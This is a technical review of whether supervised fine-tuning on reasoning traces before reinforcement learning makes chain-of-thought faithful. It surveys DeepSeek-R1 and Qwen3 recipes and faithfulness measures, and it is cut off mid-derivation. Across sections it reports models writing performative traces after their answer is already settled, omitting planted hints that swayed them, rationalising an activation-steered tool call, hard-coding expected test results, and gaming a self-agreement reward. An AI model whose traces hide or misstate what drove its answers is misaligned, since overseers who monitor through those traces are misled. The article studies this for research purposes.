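# Does Supervised Fine-Tuning on Reasoning Traces Before Reinforcement Learning Make Chain-of-Thought Faithful?

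## The two training stages and what a faithful trace is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain-of-thought, before it gives an answer. Developers commonly train such a model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example texts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own texts, and training makes those that end in a correct answer more likely. SFT on reasoning traces before RL is called a cold start. The finished model's traces read like an account of how it reached its answers, but it remains an open question whether they are such an account and whether the cold start affects this.

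A model's written trace does not always match the process that produces its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". They had trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer from its internal activations. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before the model had written a word of its trace. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about Python, the model first leaned towards the answer that holds in Python 2, then at step 38 considered how Python 3 differs, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Someone reading only the text would see deliberation in both cases. As in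 the first case, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below it in 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

### What each stage optimises

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define the SFT loss as an average over the training examples. For one example, with a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, it comes to

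$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the example response, given the prompt and every token before it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise these probabilities. In reasoning SFT, the response $y = [r; a]$ is a trace $r$ followed by an answer $a$. The loss weights all tokens equally, and since $r$ is usually far longer than $a$, most of the loss comes from the trace.

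Yu and colleagues add that optimising over long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". This claim is stronger than the formula supports, because the formula measures only the probability of the next token in text the model didn't write. A model can lower the loss by learning to reason or by learning what reasoning looks like, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

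The RL stage drops imitation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model answers a question in its own words, and a checker compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the model's code against tests. A common algorithm for turning those verdicts into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ outputs. Each gets a reward $R_i$, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

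$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule limits the effect of any single update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If four of them are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

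The checker computes $A_i$, a single number for the whole output, from the final answer alone. Suppose one of the four correct outputs contains a calculation that its answer depends on, while another contains a lucky guess and a plausible derivation. Both get 1.7, so training makes both kinds of text more likely. An outcome reward does not depend on the trace, so any link between trace and answer has to come from somewhere else. DeepSeek also added a format reward, but it only checks that the reasoning is between the right tags.

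### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

SFT before RL is older than reasoning models. OpenAI used this sequence in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. The cold start on long reasoning traces dates to a pair of DeepSeek models, only one of which was trained with it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning. The team trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with GRPO because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. The prompt template asked for reasoning and then an answer, but didn't constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy, which the training rewarded, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. But the traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese midway.

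DeepSeek-R1 was the answer to that complaint. In a supplement, *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven", because users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person thinking in the first person. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. The supplement does not list faithfulness as a reason for the cold start. It acknowledges that such patterns may win unwarranted trust from users and that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering.

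The team collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results. Another DeepSeek model, V3, refined the wording and translated stray passages into the language of the question. R1 therefore learned to imitate an edited version of what R1-Zero wrote on its way to the answer. The team also prompted V3 to keep the short solution that follows each trace faithful to that trace, but nothing in this process ensures that the trace reflects the computation inside the model.

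DeepSeek then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on this small set, and ran RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it ran SFT on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning traces sampled from the resulting model, and finished with another round of RL. Scores from the intermediate stages show both improvements and losses from the cold start.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (instruction following) |
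|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 after the first RL stage | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek attributes the drop in mathematics to the small size of the cold-start set. None of the benchmarks in this comparison provides evidence about faithfulness. The "New World Order" trace came from a later release of R1, so a cold start evidently does not rule out that kind of performative trace, though it could make such traces rarer or more common. Finding out which would require a comparison with R1-Zero, which Boppana and colleagues did not run.

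### How developers choose the traces

Alibaba's Qwen team published a fuller set of criteria in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team first discarded questions that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could answer correctly without written reasoning, so that the new model would not rely on superficial guessing. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several responses to each remaining question. The team removed responses with a wrong final answer, substantial repetition, clear signs of guesswork, inconsistency between the thinking and the summary after it, inappropriate language mixing or shifts of style, or suspicious similarity to the validation questions. None of these filters directly tests whether a response is comprehensible, though the ones for repetition and language mixing come closest.

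Neither the guesswork filter nor the consistency filter quite tests faithfulness. The guesswork filter catches traces that show their guessing, but it misses a guess that reached the right answer and was presented as a respectable derivation. Some worry that this kind of filtering teaches models to conceal. The consistency filter only compares one piece of text with another. The question filter arguably does more, because a trace is more likely to contain work the model relies on when the question is too hard to answer without one. However, difficulty was judged using an older model, not the one being trained. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) applied the same idea to images by dropping any visual mathematics problem that a text model could solve without seeing the image.

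The Qwen3 team also advises keeping the cold start small, in both examples and training steps, to leave room for RL. *iCoder-27B* (2026), on a model for industrial programming, reports a similarly minimal cold start on tasks where the base model had no verified success. Other developers in 2026 feed the output of RL back into SFT. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT set that includes successful traces from preliminary RL runs. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop, along with human inspection of how varied the model's reasoning paths are. This makes the two stages harder to separate, because the next cold start passes on whatever earlier RL did to the traces, good or bad.

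Some recipes go further and fabricate the reasoning. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, the teacher model sees the correct query in advance and writes a chain of steps that arrives at it. The developers run the resulting query to check it, then remove any trace that reveals the teacher had seen the answer. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) has a milder version. In up to a fifth of its 2,000 cold-start examples, the teacher deliberately adds a plausible but irrelevant piece of evidence and then drops it, to show the student what revision looks like. These traces are staged and don't record how the teacher reached an answer, though both methods may well be good ways to teach a skill. The ReToolSQL team reports that RL works substantially better after the warm start.

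Not everyone uses a cold start. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about video, omits it after a comparison on three benchmarks. RL alone scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4. SFT on an existing set of traces followed by RL scored 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5, below the starting model before this training on all three. The comparison tested only one set of traces, which the paper describes as noisy, and measured only accuracy.

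### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. That computation happens inside the model, so nobody can establish faithfulness by reading the trace alone. Three other properties are easily mistaken for faithfulness.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. R1's trace, which goes through the "New World Order" options three times, is legible but, judging by the probe, not faithful, while a trace that switches between Chinese and English might include every step of the calculation. Trace validity, or correctness, is whether the steps obey the rules of the task. A trace is faithful but invalid if it records an error that the model made and carried through to a wrong total, and valid but unfaithful if it gives a correct proof for an answer the model guessed. Monitorability is how well an observer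 can detect some property of the model's behaviour from the trace. If a coding model writes that it will hard-code the expected test results, an observer can catch the cheating even if the rest of the trace misdescribes how the model produced the code. The filters that developers report mostly select for legibility and correct answers.

Asking whether a cold start makes traces faithful is really asking three things.

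**Does the answer depend on the trace?** If cutting the trace short leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have been answering directly from the question. Boppana and colleagues also ran this check, stopping R1 partway through its trace and forcing it to choose an answer. On MMLU, the forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the trace, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and improved as the trace went on. Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 reached high accuracy quickly, while the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces began near chance. Most direct experiments on cold starts use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A small model may depend on its trace only because it can't answer correctly without one, and that dependence would be weak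 evidence about the effect of its training.

**Does the trace state what mattered?** An answer can depend on a trace that omits the real reason for the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. They took the average difference between a model's activations before it called a tool and before it did not, and added that difference to the activations while the model was writing. At the strongest setting, this flipped 62 of 100 decisions by Qwen3-4B from no call to a call on one benchmark, while adding a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, a user asks for a song and the only tool available sets the volume. Without the intervention, the model writes that it cannot play music. With the intervention, it writes the same thing but then argues for setting the volume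 to 100. The added activations caused the call, but the trace gives other reasons for it. This test is slightly unfair because a model may be unable to report such an intervention, and a cue planted in the prompt is a fairer test. Conversely, a trace that says "I remember this one, it's B" could state exactly what mattered even though the answer did not depend on the trace.

**Do both properties survive reinforcement learning?** A cold start might instil either property, and RL, which rewards neither, might then weaken or strengthen it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that RL weakened a much simpler property, keeping to one language. In one experiment, DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same cold-start data as R1 and applied RL. The model's traces steadily drifted into mixed languages. They stayed in one language only when DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in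 the target language, which slightly reduced coding performance. A comparable reward for faithfulness would first need a way to measure it, which is harder than counting words.

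## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers have no record of how a model actually reached an answer, so they can't check its reasoning trace against one. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) name this as a key limitation of their tests and add that it leaves unclear how much weight each test deserves. Researchers instead test for effects they would expect if the trace were faithful. Damaging the trace should change the answer if the model used it, and the trace should mention a planted cue if that cue decided the answer. A test like this can catch one kind of unfaithfulness, but a trace can pass it and still be unfaithful.

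### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, before reasoning models came into use. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, and its traces averaged four sentences. For the early-answering test, the team cut each trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and had the model answer from what remained. They measured how often this answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. They plotted the match rate against the amount of the trace kept, and the area above the curve gave one score per benchmark. The score is near zero when the model almost always gives its final answer even without a trace, and it rises as more of the shortened traces lead to a different answer.

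The score was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. The score was 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

The adding-mistakes test inserts an error into a trace instead of shortening it. In one AQuA question, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly answered 7.2%. Another model then changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, and the original model continued from there. It arrived at 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. The question still contained the correct 24%, so the model was evidently following the trace. This test ranks the eight benchmarks in almost the same order as early answering does.

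The team also tested whether traces could help for reasons other than their content. Rows of dots in place of the traces did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the traces barely reduced accuracy, so the model's word choice probably did not carry hidden information.

A model can score low on the cutting and corrupting tests just because it is good at the task. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning first. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later raised this concern and set out to check whether the size pattern holds for other models.

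A high score doesn't show that the trace improved accuracy much, either. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest early-answering score, 0.26, although writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, since it may correctly describe how the model reached the answer. Researchers still came to use these tests to measure faithfulness. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), for instance, counts reasoning split into subquestions as more faithful because corrupting it changes the answer much more often.

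### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Early answering registers only whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure how far its probability moves. They call their measure Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Take a trace of $T$ tokens, cut it after the first $k$, and force the model to answer at that point. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it now gives to the answer it produced with the full trace. With nothing cut, that probability is $p_T$. CIR averages the difference between $p_k$ and $p_T$ over all the cutting points:

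$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli($p$) is a yes-or-no distribution, here "this answer" with probability $p$ and "any other answer" with probability $1-p$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. For two probabilities $p$ and $p'$ with average $m$, it comes to

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(p'\,\|\,m)\big], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = p\ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

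In natural logarithms, JS is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

Suppose a trace has four tokens and $p_T = 0.9$. At a cut where $p_k = 0.2$, the average $m$ is 0.55, the two KL terms are 0.258 and 0.293, and JS is 0.275. At a cut where $p_k$ is already 0.9, JS is 0. Three traces score as follows.

| Trace | $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$ | JS at each cut | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
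| A derivation that settles the answer halfway | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.275, 0.275, 0, 0 | 0.14 |
| Decoration around an answer the model already had | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Filler that states the answer at the end | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.275, 0.275, 0.275, 0 | 0.21 |

CIR correctly scores the decoration at zero, but it scores the filler higher than the derivation. The filler could be, for example, three meaningless tokens followed by the letter B. The model's answer depends on this trace because the model copies the B, but the trace doesn't show a reader where the B came from. CIR rises when the probability changes late, whatever the cause, so it needs to be paired with a measure that takes account of content.

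CIR can also be too low. The sum starts at $k = 1$, so a trace that reveals the answer in its first token scores 0, even if the model could not have answered without that token. Capable models can also score too low. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 from the question alone, and the trace raises this steadily to 0.9, CIR cannot exceed about 0.03, however much the model relied on the trace.

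Trace length also complicates the measurement. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between CIR and trace length. Part of this correlation is appropriate, because a very short trace can contain nothing for an answer to depend on. On one number puzzle, for example, a Llama model's trace shrank during RL to the words "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from the prompt template.

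### Sufficiency of Reasoning

The partner is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which shows whether a trace leads another model to an answer. Yu and colleagues first delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. They then give what remains to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Both prompts tell the verifier to follow the trace exactly, to add no knowledge of its own, and to reply that it found no answer if it gets stuck. If $q$ is the question, $t'$ the trace without its answer and $\hat{y}$ the verifier's reply, then

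$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\,\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the two replies match and as 0 if they don't.

The Huhulian trace should pass, because multiplying 0.3 by 0.24 gives 7.2% with or without the question. The filler trace should fail, because it contains nothing once the B is removed, so any answer the verifier gives has to come from the question.

Taken literally, the formula would give an SR of 1 when the verifier finds no answer in either condition, because the two replies match. Elsewhere the paper describes the check as a comparison with the true final answer, which would rule out this case, but anyone reproducing SR has to decide which version to use.

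Yu and colleagues call SR permissive, since a trace can skip steps and still point to the right answer. A trace could also score well by copying out the question, because the verifier could then solve the problem in both conditions. Their stricter version, SR−, removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of verifier seems to matter little, although two small models from one company may well share weaknesses.

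SR cannot show whether a model used the trace it wrote. If the model guesses an answer first and then writes a clear derivation for it, the trace has an SR of 1 and a CIR near 0, the reverse of the filler's scores.

### Judged consistency

A less demanding method is to have another model read the trace, without intervening on the model that wrote it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, define faithfulness as the extent to which the intermediate steps logically support the final answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and response, along with a rubric that has three labels. A response is aligned (scored 1) if the reasoning coherently justifies the answer. It is partially aligned (½) if the reasoning leads towards the answer but has substantial gaps, and misaligned (0) if it contradicts the answer, doesn't address the question or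 ends in a lucky guess. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. At each checkpoint, they scored 16 responses to each of 8 training problems.

Their paper includes a case that this measure should catch. They rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and it learned to answer 0 to everything. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams and then answered 0. A reader can see from the text alone that this trace doesn't explain the answer.

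A low consistency score is therefore good evidence against a trace, but a high score is much weaker evidence in its favour. Because the judge sees only text, it would probably pass R1's performative trace about the "New World Order". *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, and judged consistency mostly measures plausibility. Cold starts train a model to write like a good reasoner, so a change of style alone is more likely to raise judged consistency than any other measure here.

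Rahman and colleagues checked their judge, o3, against two other models using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.752 with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.649 with Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are respectable, but they come from 16 outputs of one small model. The team also reports "fair alignment" between the judges and a small manual check. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that the judges are right, because the same well-written rationalisation could mislead all of them.

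### The hint test

In a hint test, the experimenter supplies part of the reason for the model's answer and so knows what it is. The model answers a question first without a cue, then with a cue to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor guessed C. Among cases where the model switches to the cued answer, the disclosure rate is the share in which the trace identifies the cue as a reason for the answer.

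The hint test predates reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in a prompt's example questions. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the bias, but its traces gave other explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test is useful because it comes close to ground truth. If adding the cue changed the answer, a trace that never mentions the cue has left out something that affected the answer.

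The disclosure rate needs careful interpretation. Suppose a hint switches 60 of a model's 200 answers, and 24 of those 60 traces mention the hint, for a disclosure rate of 40%. Another model switches only 10 answers and mentions the hint in 8 of those traces, for a rate of 80%. The second rate is twice as high, but it is based on only ten cases, and the two rates cover different questions because each model switches where its original answer was uncertain. A model whose answers vary from run to run will also sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the trace to disclose.

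The definition of disclosure can vary even within a single paper. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) used four language models to judge whether a trace explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence on the final answer. For a separate experiment on arithmetic, it used a much looser standard and counted every trace that contained the hinted number as disclosure. The hints in that experiment were right 75% of the time, so a model that did the sum properly would usually write the hinted number anyway.

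The hint test covers only one planted cue. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish faithfulness about injected hints from faithfulness in ordinary reasoning. A model might learn to mention anything that looks like a hint but omit every other influence. *Lie to Me* also reports that Meek and colleagues found models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit other key factors.

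But the hint test catches a kind of unfaithfulness that CIR and SR can miss. A model could start from the hinted answer, write a derivation skewed to reach it without mentioning the hint, and then take its final answer from that derivation. Its answer would depend on the trace, and a verifier could reach the same answer from the trace.

### Trace validity

Measuring trace validity requires checking each step against the rules of the task. A program can do this for a puzzle with fixed rules, but ordinary prose is harder to check. Yu and colleagues mention benchmarks with detailed annotations of individual steps, and systems that translate steps into formal statements and test them for logical consistency.

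In an appendix, Yu and colleagues print a trace that reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. That region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After RL, the model mistook the region for a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), gave it a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and still got the correct answer from ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

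A verifier could get 4.5 from the last few lines without seeing the question, so SR would probably be 1. A judge who checks only whether the steps lead to the answer might also pass the trace, but a validity check would fail it. None of these checks establishes whether the trace is faithful, because the model may have made a real mistake or may have invented the triangle to fit a number it already had.

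### Information flow and timing

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that don't require planting a new cue for every task. They distinguish the prompt $P$, the trace $C$ and the answer $A$. For the trace to be faithful, information should travel from the prompt through the trace to the answer, not directly from the prompt to the answer. They derive three requirements from this definition.

| Property | What it requires | How they measure it |
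|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The trace determines the answer | Low entropy $H_q(A \mid C)$ |
| Completeness | Given the trace, the prompt adds nothing about the answer | Low KL-DE or Grad-DE |
| Necessity | Changing the trace changes the answer | High KL-Nec or Grad-Nec |

Entropy is uncertainty, here that of an outside model $q$ about the answer when it has the trace. The KL measures compare the model's normal distribution over answers with its distribution when part of the text is hidden. For KL-DE, a mask stops the answer tokens from attending directly to the prompt. For KL-Nec, it stops them from attending to the trace:

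$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

The gradient measures hide nothing. Let $g_t$ be the sensitivity of the loss on the answer to a tiny change in the internal representation of token $t$. Adding up $g_t$ separately over the prompt, the trace and the answer gives three totals, $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share:

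$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the models in the same order, but KL-Nec ranked them in the opposite order. Two models are very few for a validation, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

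The KL measures also work less well when a model is nearly certain of its answers, as models often are after RL. If an answer has a probability of 1 and hiding the prompt cuts this to 0.01, KL-DE is 4.6. If hiding the prompt cuts it to 0.0001 instead, KL-DE is 9.2. The answer has become very unlikely in both cases, yet one score is double the other. Jia and colleagues observed KL-DE behaving erratically in a model like this and treat the gradient measures as their main ones.

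Measures such as Grad-Nec add up sensitivity over tokens, so the length of the trace can affect the score. If every token matters equally and the answer tokens are ignored, a 100-token prompt with a 100-token trace gives a Grad-Nec of 0.5. Lengthening the trace to 900 tokens raises it to 0.9, although no single token matters more than before. A cold start on long traces teaches a model to write long traces, so it could raise Grad-Nec through length alone. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

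Most of the measures so far face another objection. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, remark that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this by comparing the trace with the model's internal state after every step. It uses the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into word probabilities, and counts the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passes 0.3. Its main score is the share of steps at which the model has committed and the trace has stated the answer, or neither has happened yet. The score averaged 61.9% across nine models and seven benchmarks.

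In most of the mismatches, the internal signal had already settled but the trace continued. Replacing the text of those steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that the model wasn't using it. But the score measures only timing, so a trace could score perfectly while giving the wrong reasons. A model that never considers the correct answer and never writes it down also scores high, because every step counts as a match. Correct and incorrect responses therefore need separate scores, which Li and colleagues compute.

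### Comparing one study with another

Some measures test whether the answer depends on the trace, and others test whether the trace states what mattered to the answer. No measure by itself tests the third part of the question, whether both properties survive RL. To test that, researchers have to apply the same measure at several checkpoints and rule out other causes of any change in the score.

| Measure | Does the answer depend on the trace? | Does the trace state what mattered? | What else can move the score during RL |
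|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, adding mistakes | Yes | No | Skill at answering without a trace |
| CIR | Yes | No | The same, and trace length |
| SR and SR− | No | Partly: enough to reach the answer | Trace length; for SR, restating the question |
| Judged consistency | No | Only whether the stated reasons fit the answer | Writing style |
| Hint test | No | Yes, for the planted cue | Which questions the hint still switches |
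| Trace validity | No | No | Skill at the task |
| KL-DE, KL-Nec | Yes, with errors | Partly, through completeness | Certainty of the answers |
| Grad-DE, Grad-Nec | Yes, as a local estimate | Partly, through completeness | Trace length |
| Internal timing | Indirectly | No | Share of correct answers |

Two studies can therefore both report a rise in "faithfulness" while measuring different things. Rahman and colleagues use the word for judged consistency, while Yu and colleagues use it for a high CIR. A polished rationalisation scores well on judged consistency but badly on CIR. "Sufficiency" also has two meanings. SR depends on whether adding the question changes the verifier's answer, which is close to what Jia and colleagues call completeness. They use "sufficiency" for how much uncertainty remains when an outside model has the trace.

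Studies may measure the same idea on different scales. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of truncation by taking the log-probability of the answer given the full trace and subtracting its log-probability given only the steps before the cut. If the cut lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the *LIFT* score is 1.5 and the corresponding term in CIR is 0.275. If the cut lowers it to 0.001, the *LIFT* score rises to 6.8 but the CIR term rises only to 0.52. A few answers that become nearly impossible after the cut could therefore dominate an average *LIFT* score while hardly affecting CIR.

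Studies also differ in their judges and samples. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, also uses a language model to rate "faithfulness", but the judge is Qwen3-32B rather than o3. The main comparison in Rahman and colleagues includes only correct responses, while a hint test includes only answers that the hint changed. According to *Lie to Me*, Feng and colleagues found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, but tested only hints that appeal to a user's opinion, on a single benchmark.

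Absolute faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore nearly useless for comparison. A difference between two models in the same study is more informative, provided that their reasoning traces are similar in length and both models are about equally accurate when answering without a trace.

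## Why the starting point could shape what reinforcement learning does

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it can improve the trace only if the answer already depends on the trace to some degree. In theory, a cold start could help because SFT might create this dependence, which RL could then strengthen. But SFT might only teach the model to imitate the wording of reasoning traces, without making its answers depend on them.

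### When the answer does not depend on the trace

Write $q$ for the question, $t$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer. The model writes trace $t$ with probability $\pi(t \mid q)$, then gives answer $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid q, t)$. The checker returns a reward $R(a)$, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_t \pi(t \mid q)\,V(t), \qquad V(t) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid q, t)\,R(a)$$

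where $V(t)$ is the model's chance of answering correctly once it has written $t$. RL moves the parameters along the gradient of $J$, which has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_t V(t)\,\nabla \pi(t \mid q) \;+\; \sum_t \pi(t \mid q)\,\nabla V(t)$$

The first part changes which traces the model writes. The second changes how it answers after a given trace. Now suppose that, for a given question, the answer does not depend on the trace. Then $V(t)$ has the same value $V$ for every trace, and the first part becomes

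$$V \sum_t \nabla \pi(t \mid q) = V\,\nabla \sum_t \pi(t \mid q) = V\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible traces always add up to 1. The expected gradient on the trace tokens is zero, so an outcome reward cannot improve the trace.

Suppose a model writes a careful derivation 70% of the time and a vague one 30% of the time, and its answer is correct 40% of the time in both cases. Writing the careful derivation more often would leave accuracy at 40%, so it wouldn't increase the reward. The second part of the gradient can still raise accuracy from 40% to 80% without changing the traces.

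Partial dependence gives a partial signal. Subtracting the average $\bar V$ changes nothing in the first part, which then reads

$$\sum_t \pi(t \mid q)\,\big(V(t) - \bar V\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(t \mid q)$$

Only differences in success between traces the model actually writes contribute to this sum. A finer-grained reward has the same limitation. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces the checker's verdict with a score computed from the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer after a trace. If those probabilities are the same after every trace, the score is constant and the gradient on the trace is again zero.

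Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR of 0 as this kind of independence. Strictly, the derivation requires more, because CIR cuts a single trace short, while $V(t)$ has to be equal across all the traces the model might write. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B twice on each task, once with reasoning and once with a prompt that forced it to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, its accuracy was on average 0.053 lower than the direct-answering model's. On tasks where it ended with a high score on either measure, its accuracy was on average 0.18 higher. RL can apparently raise accuracy on some tasks without the trace contributing anything, though this comparison doesn't show whether the traces were useless from the start or became so during training.

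Real training departs from the derivation in several ways. The same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so an update that improves the answer tokens also changes the traces in ways the reward does not control. Training also uses finite samples, so traces that precede lucky successes get a positive advantage. These accidents cancel over many groups, but a single run can drift. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, ran one accuracy-only training objective with three random seeds and found more variation between those runs than between different reward objectives.

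The result does not hold for rewards based on format or length, because these depend on the trace. A length penalty would shorten a trace that the answer doesn't depend on, since writing less would not reduce accuracy. A limit on output length has a similar effect if long traces leave no room for the answer. Format effects can also be mistaken for reasoning. *Why2Speak* warns that a model can come to depend on the presence of a reasoning passage without depending on what it contains. In that case, $V$ is lower without a trace than with one but is the same for every trace, so RL would keep the passage but not shape its content.

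### Two routes to an answer

The derivation covers only the extreme case. A toy model, made up for illustration and not taken from a published paper, shows what might happen in between. The model reads a share $L$ of its answers off the trace and is right about those with probability $g$. It answers the rest directly and is right about those with probability $d$. The expected reward is

$$J = L g + (1 - L)\,d$$

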